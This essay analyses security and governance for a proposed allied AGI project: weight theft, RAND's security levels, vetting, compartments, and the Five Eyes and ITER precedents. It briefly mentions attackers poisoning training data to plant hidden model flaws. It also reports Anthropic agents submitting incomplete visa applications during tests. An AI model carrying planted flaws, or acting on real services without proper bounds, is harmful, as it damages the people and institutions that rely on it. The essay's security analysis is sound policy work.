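A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for every 750 words.

Methods can be just as valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of improvements could build an equally good model with an eighth of the compute.

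A multinational project has lost secrets through one member before. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He copied centrifuge designs, including German ones, and took them to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

A rival might prefer sabotage to theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers could slip corrupted data into a model's training to give it hidden flaws, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect skilled attempts. A project that took data and equipment from nine countries would have more to inspect.

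A member's researchers could also learn the project's methods legitimately and then use them at a company back home. American officials who already doubt that allies can stop chip smuggling would probably doubt their promises about this too. They could cite Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to Moscow after the Americans cleared him on Britain's word, although Belfield notes that several Americans did the same.

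The allies, for their part, fear that Washington will seize the data centres and weights. RAND lists a military takeover among 38 ways to steal weights, but most of its analysis assumes secret theft by a foreign state. A government that controls the site could take the weights much more easily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that after the June order against Anthropic's models, similar restrictions applied to an OpenAI model. Both cases showed how quickly the government can intervene in a private company's AI, though neither was a seizure.

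### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | One of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur hackers | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
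| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how highly a state prioritizes stealing the model. Leading state hackers carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful get top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. AGI would surely attract such an effort. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack, which in practice means SL5.

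In 2024 RAND wrote that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. Its experts agreed on the lower levels but not the upper. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states.

#### Where the companies stand

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 and says that some have adopted individual SL4 measures. This would be progress, but it is an outside estimate, and companies publish few details that could be used to check it.

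The same article lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally revealed information about its Mythos Preview model, then later that month exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. The article does not report that anyone copied the weights, but the contractor case shows that intruders can reach a company's models through its partners.

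Everyday practice may also be less secure than estimated. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2.

The companies have not planned well for attacks by states either. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a newsletter post about an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, found that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to stop states from stealing its weights, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards the same level.

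### Whether more members mean more leaks

Suppose, using invented figures, that each member with access to the weights has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, and that a leak in one country doesn't affect the chance of a leak in another. Each member then has a 98% chance of avoiding one that year. With nine members, the chance that all of them do is 0.98^9, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one leak. With three members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. Over five years, it grows to about 60% for nine members and 26% for three.

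An American official could fairly use this as an argument against a large partnership. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| Three members, 2% each | 6% |
| Nine members, 2% each | 17% |
| Nine members, with half of each one's risk from a flaw they all share | 10% |
| Eight members at 1% and one at 10% | 17% |
| The same nine after the weak member improves to 1% | 9% |
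| One site at 2%, with each of nine members adding a separate 0.2% | 4% |

Leaks might not be independent, because members may depend on the same software or supplier, and a failure there would expose them all at once. For a given risk per member, this makes a year with at least one leak less likely, because leaks tend to fall in the same years. But a leak could then be worse, because every member's secrets could be lost together.

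A rival would also look for the least careful member and concentrate its spying there, raising that member's risk well above the average. In the table, bringing the weak member up to the others' standard roughly halves the total risk, to 9%. Expelling that member would lower the risk only slightly further, to 8%.

It may make more sense to count people than countries. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak each year, a member that gives 200 people access has the original 2% risk. Nine members with 20 people each would have a combined risk of about 2%, and a single American company that gave 1,000 people access would have a risk of about 10%. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to as few as a few dozen people, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

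RAND warns that a less secure copy of the weights gives thieves another way to steal them, however well an organisation guards the original. Adding members increases the risk if each brings another copy and another group of people with access. A partnership of nine members could avoid much of this added risk by keeping the weights at one site.

### Whether a joint project could be safer than the companies

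Belfield expects an allied project to be more secure than private companies because governments can impose vetting and physical protection that companies cannot or will not. A company that adopted SL4 or SL5 security when its competitors did not would slow its research and lose staff to them. He therefore thinks companies are unlikely to adopt either level unless the government requires all of them to do so and helps them do it.

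Replacing several projects with one would also leave spies fewer targets. If each of five companies had a 5% chance of a leak each year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 23%, higher than the 17% for nine members. This benefit depends on the companies giving up frontier training, as MacAskill's plan requires. Under Belfield's plan, companies could continue their own frontier work for years, so his project would at first add a target.

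An American official could accept all of this and still prefer to exclude allies, because an American government project would get the same vetting, guards and single site. The comparison with companies is a good argument for government security, but does little to show that allies would improve it. The allies' clearest contribution would be protecting the chip suppliers on their own territory, and an American project would depend on those suppliers too.

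### Protections and their costs

#### American guards at American sites

Under Belfield's plan for all-American sites, American agencies would provide the guards, cyber-defence and vetting. That would leave the model weights with the government that allies fear might seize them.

The strictest security rules also favour a single site. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, any system that works directly with the weights must be inside a sealed "weight enclave" within one building. Large transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks. Training one model at several sites might be infeasible, or might require couriers to carry updates between sites every day.

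MacAskill's plan to put half the compute outside the United States would be hard to carry out under these rules. The project could train a model at one site and run finished copies at another, but it would then have to protect the weights at both sites.

#### Common vetting

Members would need to trust one another's background checks. Each government could vet its own citizens to a shared standard and have the right to reject people whom other members propose. Washington could instead vet everyone, but allied governments might not want American officials to hold files on their best researchers' finances and private lives.

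Thorough vetting may require new laws. Belfield notes that American companies cannot reject applicants for being foreign unless the government requires it. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers without government help can vet staff well enough to stop a state's spies.

The top security levels would also change how researchers work. Belfield mentions rules against having close relatives in hostile countries, a requirement to get permission before attending conferences abroad, and bans on personal devices and ordinary messaging tools. Strict secrecy can also prevent debate, and he says it helped cause false alarms in the Cold War, such as the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. He suggests strong protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts.

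#### Compartments

In a compartmented project, each researcher knows only what their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this separation the most important protection for methods, which are harder to contain than weights. A model's weights fill terabytes, but someone can give away a method in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. With strict compartments, a spy who got a job in the project would learn about only one area.

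Dividing the work into compartments would slow it, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At the highest security level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, ban remote work on the methods, restrict travel and house staff on site. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether they were worth the cost.

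Compartments could also weaken allied oversight. If Washington reserved the central ones for Americans, allies would be paying for work they could not check. A few allied inspectors could be given access to everything, but they would be prime targets for spies to recruit. Members would have to accept that risk or settle for less oversight.

#### Hardware protection

A chip can keep weights encrypted until they are inside its own processor, so someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read them. Current chips fall short of SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a partnership would have to order them early.

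Hardware can also limit how fast data leaves a site. If a model's weights take up 5 terabytes and the connection carries 1 megabyte a second (both invented figures), copying them out would take 58 days even if the thief had the whole line, which gives guards time to notice. A speed limit would not stop anyone from stealing a method that fits on one page. Some of RAND's experts also thought such limits would get in the way of ordinary work.

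#### Weights divided among members

MacAskill proposes dividing the key among the founders as a safeguard against an American takeover, but this would also protect stored weights from outside thieves. If each of nine founders had an independent 2% chance of losing its part in a given year, the chance of a thief collecting the six parts needed would be about 1 in 200 million. If each founder held a full working copy instead, the chance of a theft would be 17%.

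The tiny figure is misleading because independence matters even more here. If all nine founders used the same key-storage device and it had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the risk would be about 1%, or two million times the earlier figure. Members could reduce the danger by using devices from different makers. Once the project unlocked the weights for use, their safety would again depend on the chips, guards and staff.

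### The Five Eyes record

Belfield cites the Five Eyes as evidence that allies can satisfy US security concerns. The alliance grew out of an agreement on intercepted communications that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years. The intelligence sharing continued even though Congress cut off most atomic exchange with Britain five months after the first agreement, so the United States can evidently trust an ally with one kind of secret while withholding another.

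The alliance has had many serious leaks:

- Geoffrey Prime, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, spied for the Soviet Union from 1968.
- Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until his arrest in 2012. He had access to a network that the five countries shared.
- Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of American and allied documents in 2013.
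- Cameron Ortis, a senior intelligence official in the Canadian police, leaked secrets to people under investigation. A jury convicted him in 2023.
- Jack Teixeira, a junior American airman, posted classified documents online before his arrest in 2023.

The alliance survived all of these, which suggests that a leak need not end a partnership. Two of the five people were American, so the list gives little support to the idea that leaks come mainly from weaker members. Snowden and Teixeira held junior or contract positions but could read far more than their jobs required. Compartments and smaller access lists should reduce this problem.

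The comparison with intelligence sharing may still be too favourable to an AGI project. Intelligence agencies hold many separate secrets, so they can lose one source and keep the rest, but a single theft of weights could give a rival the whole model. Agencies can also mark a document "Americans only" and go on sharing others. If a joint laboratory did this often, its other members would be excluded from much of the work.

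Politics has also strained the Five Eyes alliance. The United States reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand in 1985, after New Zealand refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the White House adviser Peter Navarro wanted to expel Canada from the alliance, which he denied. That July, according to CBS News, the Director of National Intelligence ordered agencies not to share information about the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with the other four members. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

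AI caused further strain in 2026. The June order against Anthropic's models made no exception for the other Five Eyes members, and British officials later lost permission to test advanced American models until October. Despite decades of sharing intelligence with the United States, the four allies had no secure right to use American AI, let alone help build it.

### The four founders outside the Five Eyes

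The proposed founders outside the Five Eyes are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. All four already have some access to American secrets. The Netherlands and Germany receive classified material through NATO, and Japan and South Korea have agreements with the United States on protecting military information. But Belfield notes that the United States shares its most sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes, and RAND's SL5 calls for protection equal to that of American top-secret intelligence.

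To meet that standard, the four would have to make several changes:

- Give their researchers background checks that Washington accepts as equal to its own highest clearance.
- Allow officials to vet employees of private AI companies and suppliers, and not only civil servants and soldiers.
- Build rooms and data centres to the shared standard if they want to do sensitive work at home.
- Punish anyone who passes the project's weights or methods to a foreign country, including a friendly one.

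Japan has already begun extending security clearances to cover sensitive economic information and the company employees who handle it, under a law that took effect in May 2025. The law may need to go further, because it was not designed for a project that every major spy agency would target. Germany and the Netherlands would need a security reason to refuse jobs to citizens of other EU countries, who normally have the right to work there.

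In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. Dutch law can therefore punish such theft, but in this case the punishment came after the information had been passed on.

The four countries could join sooner if they sent a few vetted researchers to a guarded American site and kept no weights at home, but they would then have little to bargain with if Washington shut them out. A gradual approach would let each country receive an encrypted copy of the weights, and later a working one, as it passed joint inspections. Washington would have to agree in advance on what the inspections would test, or it could keep finding new reasons to delay.

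## Opening talks, legal form and approval by Congress

Before members could share or inspect anything, Washington would have to open talks, choose a legal form for the agreement and get money from Congress. MacAskill proposes that allies form a bloc before they bargain with the United States, while Belfield proposes starting with a small joint project and expanding it. Under either plan, the United States could later leave or pay less than it promised. It has done both with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in France.

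### A bloc first or a pilot first

#### MacAskill's bloc

MacAskill's note for Forethought describes four steps. Advocates inside the United States persuade the government to begin talks, and a small group of other democracies forms a coalition in advance. The coalition then strikes a deal with Washington, and other countries are invited to join. He argues that a small group can agree faster, as Intelsat's founders did, and that allies that bargain together would get better terms and be a stronger check on American power afterwards.

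Washington could play the eight allied founders off against one another by negotiating with them one at a time. For example, it could offer the Netherlands early access to new models in return for tighter limits on ASML's sales to China. The other seven would then have less to bargain with, and each would fear being left out, so they might accept weaker terms. The eight could make this harder by agreeing beforehand that none would sign without a say in major decisions.

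They might not keep to such an agreement, because Washington could offer its Five Eyes partners better terms than Germany or South Korea, much as it used non-European allies as a counterweight in the Intelsat talks.

A bloc could also look hostile. The State Department has already drafted a letter against "duplicative initiatives", and American officials might see a group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as preparation for a chip embargo. MacAskill's list of possible threats includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war, though he expects such threats only if AGI seems close. An ally that raised them now would probably end the talks. A bloc would seem friendlier if it began by offering money, chips and researchers and accepting that the United States would hold the largest share.

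#### Belfield's five phases

Belfield starts with Washington and its allies already at the same table:

1. **Agreement on a pilot.** The governments settle the structure, funding, companies and location. Other buyers will already have ordered the newest chips, so the project promises to buy the next generation before it exists.
2. **The pilot.** The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with thorough risk assessments and tests. Members get access to the result.
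3. **Larger clusters.** If the pilot goes well, members pay for a new cluster with each generation of chips. Belfield compares this to CERN, which built one particle accelerator after another, each larger than the last.
4. **Other projects join.** The partnership gets the best chips first, and private and national developers gradually join it.
5. **Agreements with adversaries.** China and other rivals stay outside, but the project shares information with them and may admit inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties.

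Under this sequence, Washington would have to commit much less at the start. Congress would pay for one cluster, and officials could see whether allies protected secrets before sharing more with them. Besides providing money, the government could help the project get land, permits and electricity quickly.

Starting with a pilot would be slow. If governments agreed on one in late 2027 and waited a year or two for the next chips, training might start in 2029. A second cluster might follow in 2030 or 2031, by which time an American company could have built AGI. Allies would also have to pay for the pilot before knowing what votes or access they would get in later phases, when the United States might need them less.

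Allies could combine the two approaches by agreeing privately on their minimum terms and then proposing a pilot together. The pilot agreement would set out what members would receive if the pilot succeeded, such as a vote on releasing the second model. The first request to Washington would be small, and allies would settle their rights before spending their money.

### Events that could make Washington receptive

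MacAskill wants detailed plans ready in case some event changes political opinion suddenly, as Sputnik did for nuclear sharing with Britain. Several kinds of event could have a similar effect on AI:

- A Chinese model overtakes the American ones, so Washington wants its allies' resources.
- Investors stop paying for ever larger data centres, and the companies need public money.
- A crisis over Taiwan interrupts the supply of chips.
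- An AI system causes serious harm that its developer cannot contain.

None of these would necessarily lead to a partnership. A frightened government might take over the American companies and exclude foreigners, or try to stop development altogether. Barnett and Scher (2025) compare such responses in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. They consider a national American project likely to limit misuse, but rate its risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of the AI as high. They prefer to build the technical and legal means for an international halt before politicians want one. Allies that want a partnership have the same reason to prepare early, since officials in a crisis would probably adopt whichever plan was ready.

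The incidents of 2026 have so far pushed Washington towards domestic oversight. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests that summer. Clayton said in response that developers were responsible for what their products did. He made incident reporting a priority for the Super Intelligence Force but did not want to hold companies back. So calls to slow down, including Representative Ansari's call for an urgent pause, had not persuaded him.

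Allies hardly feature in the reported plans for the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among those the Force will consult, but no foreign governments. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers risks to banks, energy and water, and the question of whether laboratories should have to report security breaches. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state whom the same article lists as an outside participant, could be a contact for allies.

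The November elections may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which should give them more leverage over government funding and foreign policy from January 2027, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*. But the voters described in the article were worried about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, so the result is not a mandate for sharing AI. Some Democrats might welcome allied oversight of a President they distrust, while others might refuse to give his administration a powerful AI project at all.

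### Three legal forms

The United States can make a binding international agreement in three ways, which differ in who has to approve the agreement and what it can do without further legislation.

| | Treaty | Agreement approved by both houses | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | President and two-thirds of the senators voting | President and majorities in both houses | President alone |
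| Money | Needs a separate law | The same law can authorise it, though Congress usually provides it year by year | Only money that Congress has already provided for such work |
| Export exemptions | Usually need a separate law | The same law can create them | Only those that departments can already grant |
| Ban on outside training | Needs a separate law to punish violators | The same law can impose it | None, beyond the President's existing powers |
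| Exit by a later President | Probably by giving notice | Probably by giving notice, but the law stays until Congress repeals it | At once, or after any agreed notice |

#### A treaty

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Democrats will have at least 54 seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026), so even a united party would need up to 13 Republicans. Mesa doubts that the party is united, because democratic socialists and moderates both claim credit for the victory.

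The House has no vote on a treaty, but it would still have to approve the money. Congress would probably also have to pass a law to exempt the project from export controls. In 2007 the United States signed treaties with Britain and Australia to ease arms exports, but the Senate did not approve them until 2010. Congress then had to pass a law to carry them out.

A later President could withdraw from a treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The December 2023 defence act that provided for the AUKUS exemption also barred Presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. Congress could pass a similar law for an AGI treaty, though lawyers disagree about whether it can bind a President in this way.

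#### An agreement approved by both houses

Congress can pass an ordinary law that approves an agreement, or one that tells the President in advance what he may agree to. The United States joined ITER the second way. Either kind of law needs a simple majority in each house, though in practice most bills need 60 senators to end debate. A united Democratic party would then need six Republicans instead of the 13 needed for a treaty. Congress has also used special rules to let trade agreements pass by simple majority without amendments. Allies would want the same rules, because senators could otherwise rewrite terms that nine governments had already settled.

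This form suits a partnership best. One law could authorise the spending, create the export exemptions and restrict training outside the project. If a later President withdrew from the partnership, the restriction on American companies would remain in force until Congress repealed it. That could hurt the allies if the law then reserved frontier training for a purely American project, so they should ask for the restriction to end if the United States leaves.

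#### An executive agreement

A President could sign an executive agreement within days. It could cover joint testing, warnings about incidents, staff exchanges and small projects that departments can fund from existing budgets. The Commerce Department could support it with a licence exception.

It could not by itself ban an American company from training a model. The President might achieve part of this through the Defense Production Act, which Belfield considers the government's main legal tool. He describes it as mostly a power to make companies fill government orders first. The Act might therefore give the project priority for chips, but it is poorly suited to banning a competitor's training run.

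The next President could also drop the agreement. Since 2017 the United States has left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and left again, each time on the President's decision alone. An executive agreement is therefore good enough for a pilot if members can accept losing what they put in, but it is a poor basis for members to give up their own frontier training.

### ITER: joining, leaving and paying

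ITER is a better guide than any of the weapons programmes to how reliably the United States keeps its commitments to a shared science project, because Congress approves ITER's funding every year and few senators regard it as vital to defence.

#### The exit in the 1990s

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the ITER fusion reactor in November 1985, partly to ease the Cold War. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and several European countries then worked on the design. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), the United States withdrew in 1999 after Congress objected that the reactor was too expensive, too large and technically unsound. Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* attributes the withdrawal to pressure from James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House science committee.

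AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) dates the U.S. exit to 1998. The two dates probably refer to different stages of the same departure, since the Energy Department paid part of the closing costs from its 1998 budget. Leaving cost only $19.3 million in total, which GAO's auditors found reasonable in *Fusion Research* (1999).

The other partners carried on and cut the estimated cost to about $5 billion. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would return. By leaving, the country had helped bring about the cheaper design that the project's critics wanted, and it did not lose its place.

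#### The return and its conditions

In 2005 Congress passed a law setting conditions for American membership in ITER. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists them in full. The agreement had to define what the United States would pay and protect it from cost overruns in other members' components. American companies had to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts. American researchers had to get all the data and a fair share of the experiments, and the government had to have a role in every collective decision.

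Congress would probably set similar conditions for an AGI partnership. The manufacturing condition could cause trouble, since allies make most of the chips, and the data condition would prevent any ally from keeping its own contribution secret.

The seven members signed the agreement in November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. The United States pays 9.09% of the cost of building the reactor and will pay 13% of the cost of running it. Leaving is now harder than it was in the 1990s. According to GAO, a member could not withdraw for the first ten years, and one that leaves still owes all the components and cash it promised for construction.

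#### Uneven funding

These obligations did not guarantee steady payments. The first budget after the agreement took effect was supposed to include $160 million for ITER, but Congress cut this to $26 million. The Congressional Research Service gives the yearly amounts in 2023 dollars, of which these show the largest swings:

| Fiscal year | US funding for ITER | Share of the US fusion budget |
|---|---|---|
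| 2007 | $90 million | 19% |
| 2008 | $37 million | 9% |
| 2009 | $180 million | 32% |
| 2011 | $109 million | 22% |
| 2014 | $255 million | 40% |
| 2017 | $62 million | 13% |
| 2020 | $280 million | 36% |
| 2024 | $240 million | 30% |

Some senators also wanted to leave ITER altogether. *US will stay in ITER* (Kramer, 2014) reports that the Senate's version of the 2015 spending bill would have ended American participation and provided $75 million to close out contracts. The final law gave ITER $150 million. In 2016 the Energy Department advised staying for now and asked the next administration to reconsider, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016). The Senate's appropriations committee called for withdrawal again in 2017, as AIP's *National Academies Panel Warns Against US Withdrawal From ITER* notes. Congress instead reaffirmed American membership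 by law in 2020. American funding for ITER is still modest, at roughly $170 million for 2026, or about 21% of an $806 million fusion budget, by the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*.

The senators had reasons for their position, since the estimated cost to the United States rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013, and much of the money came out of domestic research. But paying late also raised the project's cost. GAO attributes $544 million of the increase after 2008 to delays, which resulted partly from ITER's slipping schedule and partly from limits on US funding.

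#### What the same cut would do to an AGI project

ITER could survive an American shortfall because the United States pays only a small part of the cost, but under MacAskill's plan it would pay more than half. Its $520 billion share, spread over five years, would be $104 billion a year. A cut as deep as the one in 2008 would reduce that to about $17 billion. The $87 billion shortfall would be nearly three times what the eight allied founders together would pay that year.

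Congress could reduce this danger by providing several years of funding at once, though a later Congress could take back any unspent money. Members could also adopt a clause that issues shares only for money received. If the United States paid $17 billion and the other founders paid their full $30 billion, the United States would get 36% of the founders' new shares that year instead of 78%. The prospect of losing shares would give senators a strong reason to approve payments on time, but it might also lead Washington to reject the clause.

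### Signs that persuasion is failing

An American government could discuss a partnership for years without intending to create one. Most of the warning signs also have harmless explanations, so allies would need to know what evidence would show whether the government was serious.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington offers access to models but no part in developing them | Access is the first stage | A date when allied researchers join a particular training run |
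| Officials make promises without proposing a law | Congress has been busy | A bill with sponsors from both parties |
| The President's budget contains nothing for the project | Talks began too late in the year | A request in the next budget |
| Washington bargains with members separately | The issue concerns only one country | Whether it still accepts the group's common terms |
| A new export control stops joint work | There is a real emergency | Prompt consultation and an exemption for the project |
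| The pilot falls far behind the companies' models | The chips came late | A firm order for newer ones |

The lack of a law is the most serious of these, as Britain learned in 1946. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, similarly said that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

Two early signs of the US position will be the Force's report and the President's next budget request, both due by 1 February 2027. The budget deadline is set by law, but Presidents often miss it. If either document doesn't mention allies, that would not prove much, since nobody has yet opened formal talks. A recommendation for a purely American project would be a much worse sign for a partnership.

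### Fallbacks

#### Joint testing

Allies could ask to test American models before release and share the results. This costs little, requires no new law and leaves Washington in control of its models. Such cooperation had already begun when Belfield wrote in 2024. Ten countries and the EU had formed a network of AI safety institutes, and its members included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Belfield thought the network could grow into an international agency that sets safety standards and checks whether countries follow them.

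Allied experts would learn from testing how the most capable models behave and which dangers to prepare for. Both sides would also get practice handling secrets together. But testers can only report what they find, not stop a release, and Washington can shut them out, as British officials learned in 2026.

#### Guaranteed access

An ally could also settle for a contract that guarantees its hospitals, ministries and companies access to American models. Washington would find this easy to accept because it would be selling American products without sharing secrets.

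The guarantee would need to be written into law, since the Commerce Department could otherwise cut off the service by letter. Even then, allies would depend on a system they had no part in designing. Accepting the guarantee could also weaken their case for anything more, because a government that already has access has less reason to risk a quarrel over votes. A contract for two or three years, with no promise to stop training their own models, would leave them free to seek more later.

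#### An allied project with an open place

The third fallback is for allies to build AI together and let the United States join later. MacAskill calls the idea an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that several governments backed to compete with Boeing. Airbus's history suggests that such a project could catch up, but slowly. Airbus delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in yearly deliveries until 2003.

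The United States rejoined ITER after its partners had kept the project going, but it had no larger fusion reactor of its own. It leads the world in AI, so it would join an allied AI project only for something it could not easily buy, such as priority on scarce chips or a safety method that its companies lacked. The founders could make joining easier by meeting American security standards from the start and setting the entry price in advance. They should not reserve a majority for Washington, because they would then have to give up control of a project they had paid for alone.

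Joint testing is the best of the three to begin with, because it is useful even if it leads to no further agreement and doesn't weaken the allies' bargaining position. A short access contract would protect public services in the meantime. An allied project is the only fallback that would give allies much control over advanced AI, but also the most expensive and the most likely to antagonise Washington. If allies want it as a real alternative, they would have to start before talks fail, because the chips and electricity would take years to secure.
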